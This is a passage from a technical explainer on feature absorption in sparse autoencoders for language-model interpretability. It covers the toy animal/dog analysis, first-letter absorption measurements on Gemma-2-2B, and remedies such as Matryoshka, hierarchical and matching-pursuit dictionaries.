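where W and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant vector c′:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c′.

A dictionary vector together with its weight is a latent, and a latent is active when its weight is above zero. The dictionary often has tens of thousands of vectors, far more than the activation has dimensions, so the training objective has to discourage using many at once. A common choice is

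‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty with strength λ. Other versions add a fixed penalty for each active latent or limit how many can be active.

All of these treat the dictionary as an unordered set of separate latents, and their objectives have no term for one concept implying another. An active "French" latent counts the same toward sparsity whether or not a "food" latent is also active, which is reasonable for concepts that occur independently.

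### Why an animal latent can be inactive on dogs

Let a be the animal part of an activation and r the part that distinguishes dogs from other animals. Suppose both have length one and are at right angles. The theory of category vectors predicts the right angle, because a is the parent's vector and r is the child's vector minus the parent's. A generic animal's activation is a, and a dog's is a + r.

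The obvious dictionary contains a and r, and a dog activates both latents. A dictionary of a and a + r can also reconstruct a dog, using only the second latent, provided that the animal latent is inactive on dogs. The encoder can keep the animal latent inactive by measuring it along a − r, which has dot product 1 with a and 0 with a + r.

| Dictionary | Active latents for a generic animal | Active latents for a dog | L1 cost of a dog |
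|---|---|---|---|
| a and r | 1 | 2 | 2λ |
| a and a + r | 1 | 1 | λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. If animals appear in 25% of activations and dogs in 5%, the second dictionary lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. Its "animal" latent is active only for animals other than dogs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

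The proof covers a continuous range of solutions between the two dictionaries. For any δ from 0 to 1, the encoder can measure the animal latent along a − δr while the dictionary contains a and r + δa. Reconstruction stays perfect, and the L1 penalty for a dog is λ(2 − δ), which is lowest at δ = 1. A penalty on the number of active latents also favors δ = 1, but it doesn't fall until δ reaches 1. The proof lets dictionary vectors have any length. If they must have length one, a dog has weight √2 on the combined vector, so its L1 penalty is √2λ, still less than the 2λ at δ = 0.

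Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, broader feature, the broader feature's latent became inactive whenever the narrower feature was present. The effect was weaker when the narrower feature occurred with the broader one only 95% of the time. In that case, the broader feature's latent had a weight of 1.00 when the broader feature occurred alone and 0.67 when both were present.

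In the theory, a category's vector contains its parent's vector, so the combined vector a + r is the vector for *dog*. Absorption therefore gives the "dog" latent the correct vector, but the animal latent no longer identifies all animals. An inactive animal latent also doesn't show that the model lacks an animal direction, because the artificial data contained the broader feature in every such case.

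### Measuring absorption with first letters

Researchers can detect missing activations in a real model only if they know when a latent should be active. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, where the correct answer is rarely in doubt. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S, so the two categories are nested as "dog" and "animal" are.

In one study, researchers gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the hidden state at the word to be spelled. In one autoencoder for layer 3, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a separate "short" latent was active instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But its weight was about five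 times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction.

Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced Gemma's preference for the correct letter. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first removed the latent's component along the probe direction. This is good evidence that Gemma used a direction for "starts with S" on a word where the latent for that feature was inactive.

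Their absorption rate counts a word when four conditions hold:

- the probe recognises the first letter;
- none of the main latents for that letter is active;
- the latent with the largest effect on the answer has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe;
- that effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 on the scale of logits.

Chanin and colleagues calculate the absorption rate by dividing the number of absorption cases by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is merely weak. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the spelling information away from the word. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some of their own for Qwen2 and Llama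 3.2. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer latents at a time.

Much of the later work still relies on first-letter spelling tasks, which are convenient but don't test a taxonomy. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains a dictionary with a hierarchy among its latents and measures absorption with these tasks. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a test on families of concepts. It counts full absorption when the main latents are inactive and another latent accounts for at least 40% of the projection onto the probe direction. Since this criterion doesn't involve intervening on the model, its rates aren't directly comparable with those of Chanin and colleagues.

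### Nested dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective to discourage absorption. They ordered the latents and trained nested dictionaries, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation on their own. For Gemma-2-2B, the five dictionaries contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The objective adds up their reconstruction errors.

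Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. For a dog, this dictionary's squared error is 1 if the animal latent is active, since only r is missing, and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption still means one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now increases the error of the smallest one.

Bussmann and colleagues trained the autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with six other designs. The table compares their autoencoders with the standard version of the same method, at an average of 40 active latents per token.

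| Measure | Matryoshka | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell substantially with only a small loss of accuracy, although training took about 50% longer. Dictionary vectors were also less similar to their nearest neighbors on average, as expected if narrow vectors contained less of the broad ones.

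The broad latents may still be unreliable even when they are active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes hard absorption, in which the parent latent is inactive, from soft absorption, in which the parent is active but tends to be weaker when the child latent is stronger. Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption but remained susceptible to soft absorption.

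The two-vector example shows how an L1 penalty can cause this. With the smaller dictionary's error included, the cost of a dog is

1 + δ² + λ(2 − δ),

which is lowest at δ = λ/2 for small λ. If λ is 0.2, the animal latent has weight 0.9 on dogs and 1 on generic animals. This can't be the whole explanation for the Gemma autoencoders, which limit the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't use such a latent to compare how strongly two texts express "animal".

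### A hierarchy in the architecture

Muchane, Richardson, Park and Veitch started from the geometry of category vectors itself. The design that Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, propose has two levels. Each top-level latent, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder for narrower concepts, which works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions. For an activation h, the method has three steps:

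1. Choose the 32 strongest top-level latents.
2. For each, project h into the latent's subspace and choose one of its 16 or 64 sublatents.
3. Add the top-level vectors and the sublatents' vectors to reconstruct h.

A corgi is represented as "dog" plus a vector for "corgi, given dog". The corgi sublatent can contribute only if the dog latent is chosen. The objective also includes the reconstruction error from the top-level latents alone, with a weight of 0.1, so that these latents have to be useful without their sublatents.

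Muchane and colleagues trained this design on a billion hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents, and absorption on first letters increased more slowly as the dictionary grew. Translations of the same sentence also activated more similar sets of latents. The sets of the eight strongest latents at the end of each sentence differed between English and French by 8.4 latents on average, out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder. For French and Spanish, the figures were 5.7 and 7.2. These improvements are moderate, and if the comparison covered only top-level latents, some differences between languages may have moved into the sublatents.

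The learned hierarchy may not be a taxonomy. A "marriage" latent had sublatents for divorce and engagement, which are related to marriage but are not kinds of it. A "Bay Area" latent had a sublatent for Stanford, which is a place in the Bay Area. An "airports" latent had sublatents for US airports, airport size and the word "airport". The architecture guarantees that a sublatent is active only when its broader latent is, but it doesn't require the sublatent's concept to be a subcategory of the broader one.

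Muchane and colleagues also trained the design on Gemma's token vectors, where the theory applies directly. The latents had no coherent meaning unless the researchers whitened the vectors first. Whitening plausibly helps because it gives every direction the same variance, so the reconstruction error no longer favors directions just because token vectors vary a lot along them. Even with whitening, most words activated their sublatents only weakly. One of the clearer cases was "Chicago", which activated a latent for US states and, within it, a sublatent for Midwestern states.

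### Choosing one vector at a time

A standard encoder computes all the weights at once. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead used matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses dictionary vectors one at a time. At each step it picks the vector onto which the activation has the largest projection, subtracts that projection, and repeats the process on the remainder. The remainder is always at right angles to the vector just chosen, so if the algorithm chooses *animal* first, the next vector has to represent whatever distinguishes that animal from others.

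One experiment used artificial data with 20 concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Two standard autoencoders absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels separate but gave siblings directions with negative cosine similarity, which was absent from the data. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, as long as the siblings were not too similar.

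The Matryoshka objective may cause the negative cosines. Suppose a parent always occurs with one of three equally common children, whose distinctive parts are at right angles. A small dictionary with a single latent for the family reconstructs the data best if that latent also contains the average of those parts. Subtracting this average from each child's part leaves three vectors with cosines of −0.5. These cosines are a distortion in the artificial data, where the parts are at right angles, but the exact theory predicts the same cosines between child-parent differences when three equal subcategories cover a category. Whether the Matryoshka result is an error therefore depends on what the parent vector should represent.

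Matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption either. If the dictionary contains both a and the normalized sum of a and r, a dog's activation has a projection of 1 onto the first and 1.41 onto the second. The algorithm selects the combined vector, which leaves no remainder, so the animal latent stays inactive. The method separates the vectors it uses for a given activation, but doesn't guarantee that the parent will be one of them.

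Most of Costa and colleagues' tests on trained networks used image and image-text models, where matching pursuit explained more variance with the same number of latents. They caution that their method may suit categorical structure poorly, so it is unclear how far the results would extend to how language models represent kinds of animal.

### The parent and its differences as a dictionary

The orthogonality theorem of Park and colleagues suggests a dictionary containing *animal*, *mammal* − *animal* and *bird* − *animal*. These could replace the vectors for *animal*, *mammal* and *bird*, which overlap because the *mammal* and *bird* vectors both contain the *animal* vector.

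The two sets span the same space, so they can reconstruct activations equally well. They differ in the weights they assign:

| Dictionary | Weights for a mammal | Weights for a bird |
|---|---|---|
| *animal*, *mammal*, *bird* | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| *animal*, *mammal* − *animal*, *bird* − *animal* | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

With the difference vectors, the weight on *animal* is 1 for every animal, and a researcher can replace a mammal with a bird without changing that weight. The researcher can also compute it with a single dot product, because *animal* is at right angles to both difference vectors. With the category vectors, the weight on *animal* is 0 for mammals and birds, even though both are animals.

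But the differences need more active latents. Representing a dog as an organism, animal, mammal and dog takes four of them, while the *dog* vector alone takes one. Both versions need one dictionary vector per category, so the differences don't make the dictionary smaller. A sparsity penalty alone will therefore favor the category vectors, which again results in absorption. To get the differences, researchers have to change the objective, build the differences into the architecture, or compute them afterwards by removing the parent's component from each child's vector. The last option requires knowing which latents are nested and, in a hidden layer, choosing an inner product.

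On artificial data, dictionaries can recover the differences. Bussmann and colleagues recovered them with Matryoshka training, apart from small errors, and Costa and colleagues did so with matching pursuit. The evidence from language models is indirect. Lower absorption and less similar dictionary vectors would be expected from a dictionary of differences, but neither Bussmann and colleagues nor Muchane and colleagues compared a learned vector with an independently estimated *mammal* − *animal*.

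### Same activations, different dictionaries

In the comparison on Gemma, the Matryoshka and standard autoencoders were trained on the same activations in the same order, but the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 and the standard one 0.49. The presence or absence of a complete latent for a broad concept is therefore only weak evidence about whether the model represents that concept separately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that the nested objective doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

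The strength of the penalty alone can determine which level of a hierarchy a dictionary represents. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, of which k members are active at once, each at a distance α from the family's shared direction. A latent for each member costs λk and leaves no error, where λ is now the price of an active latent. A single family latent costs λ plus an error of kα². The family latent is cheaper when

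λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With three active fruits and α = 0.5, the boundary is at 0.375. The activations are identical on either side of it, but the dictionary with the lower loss changes from apple, banana and pear to fruit. Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for this collapse into the family latent, although here the narrow latents disappear. With only one active member, the family latent never gives a lower loss.

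Comparisons within a single dictionary avoid part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues propose looking for parent-child structure among the dictionary vectors of WordNet families and comparing it with families whose siblings are random. They fix the statistic on one set of families before testing it on others. Since the real and random families come from the same dictionary, and so share a training objective, a consistent difference between them would be evidence of structure in the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses that structure, one would still have to intervene, as Chanin and colleagues did with the component of "short" that encodes its first letter.
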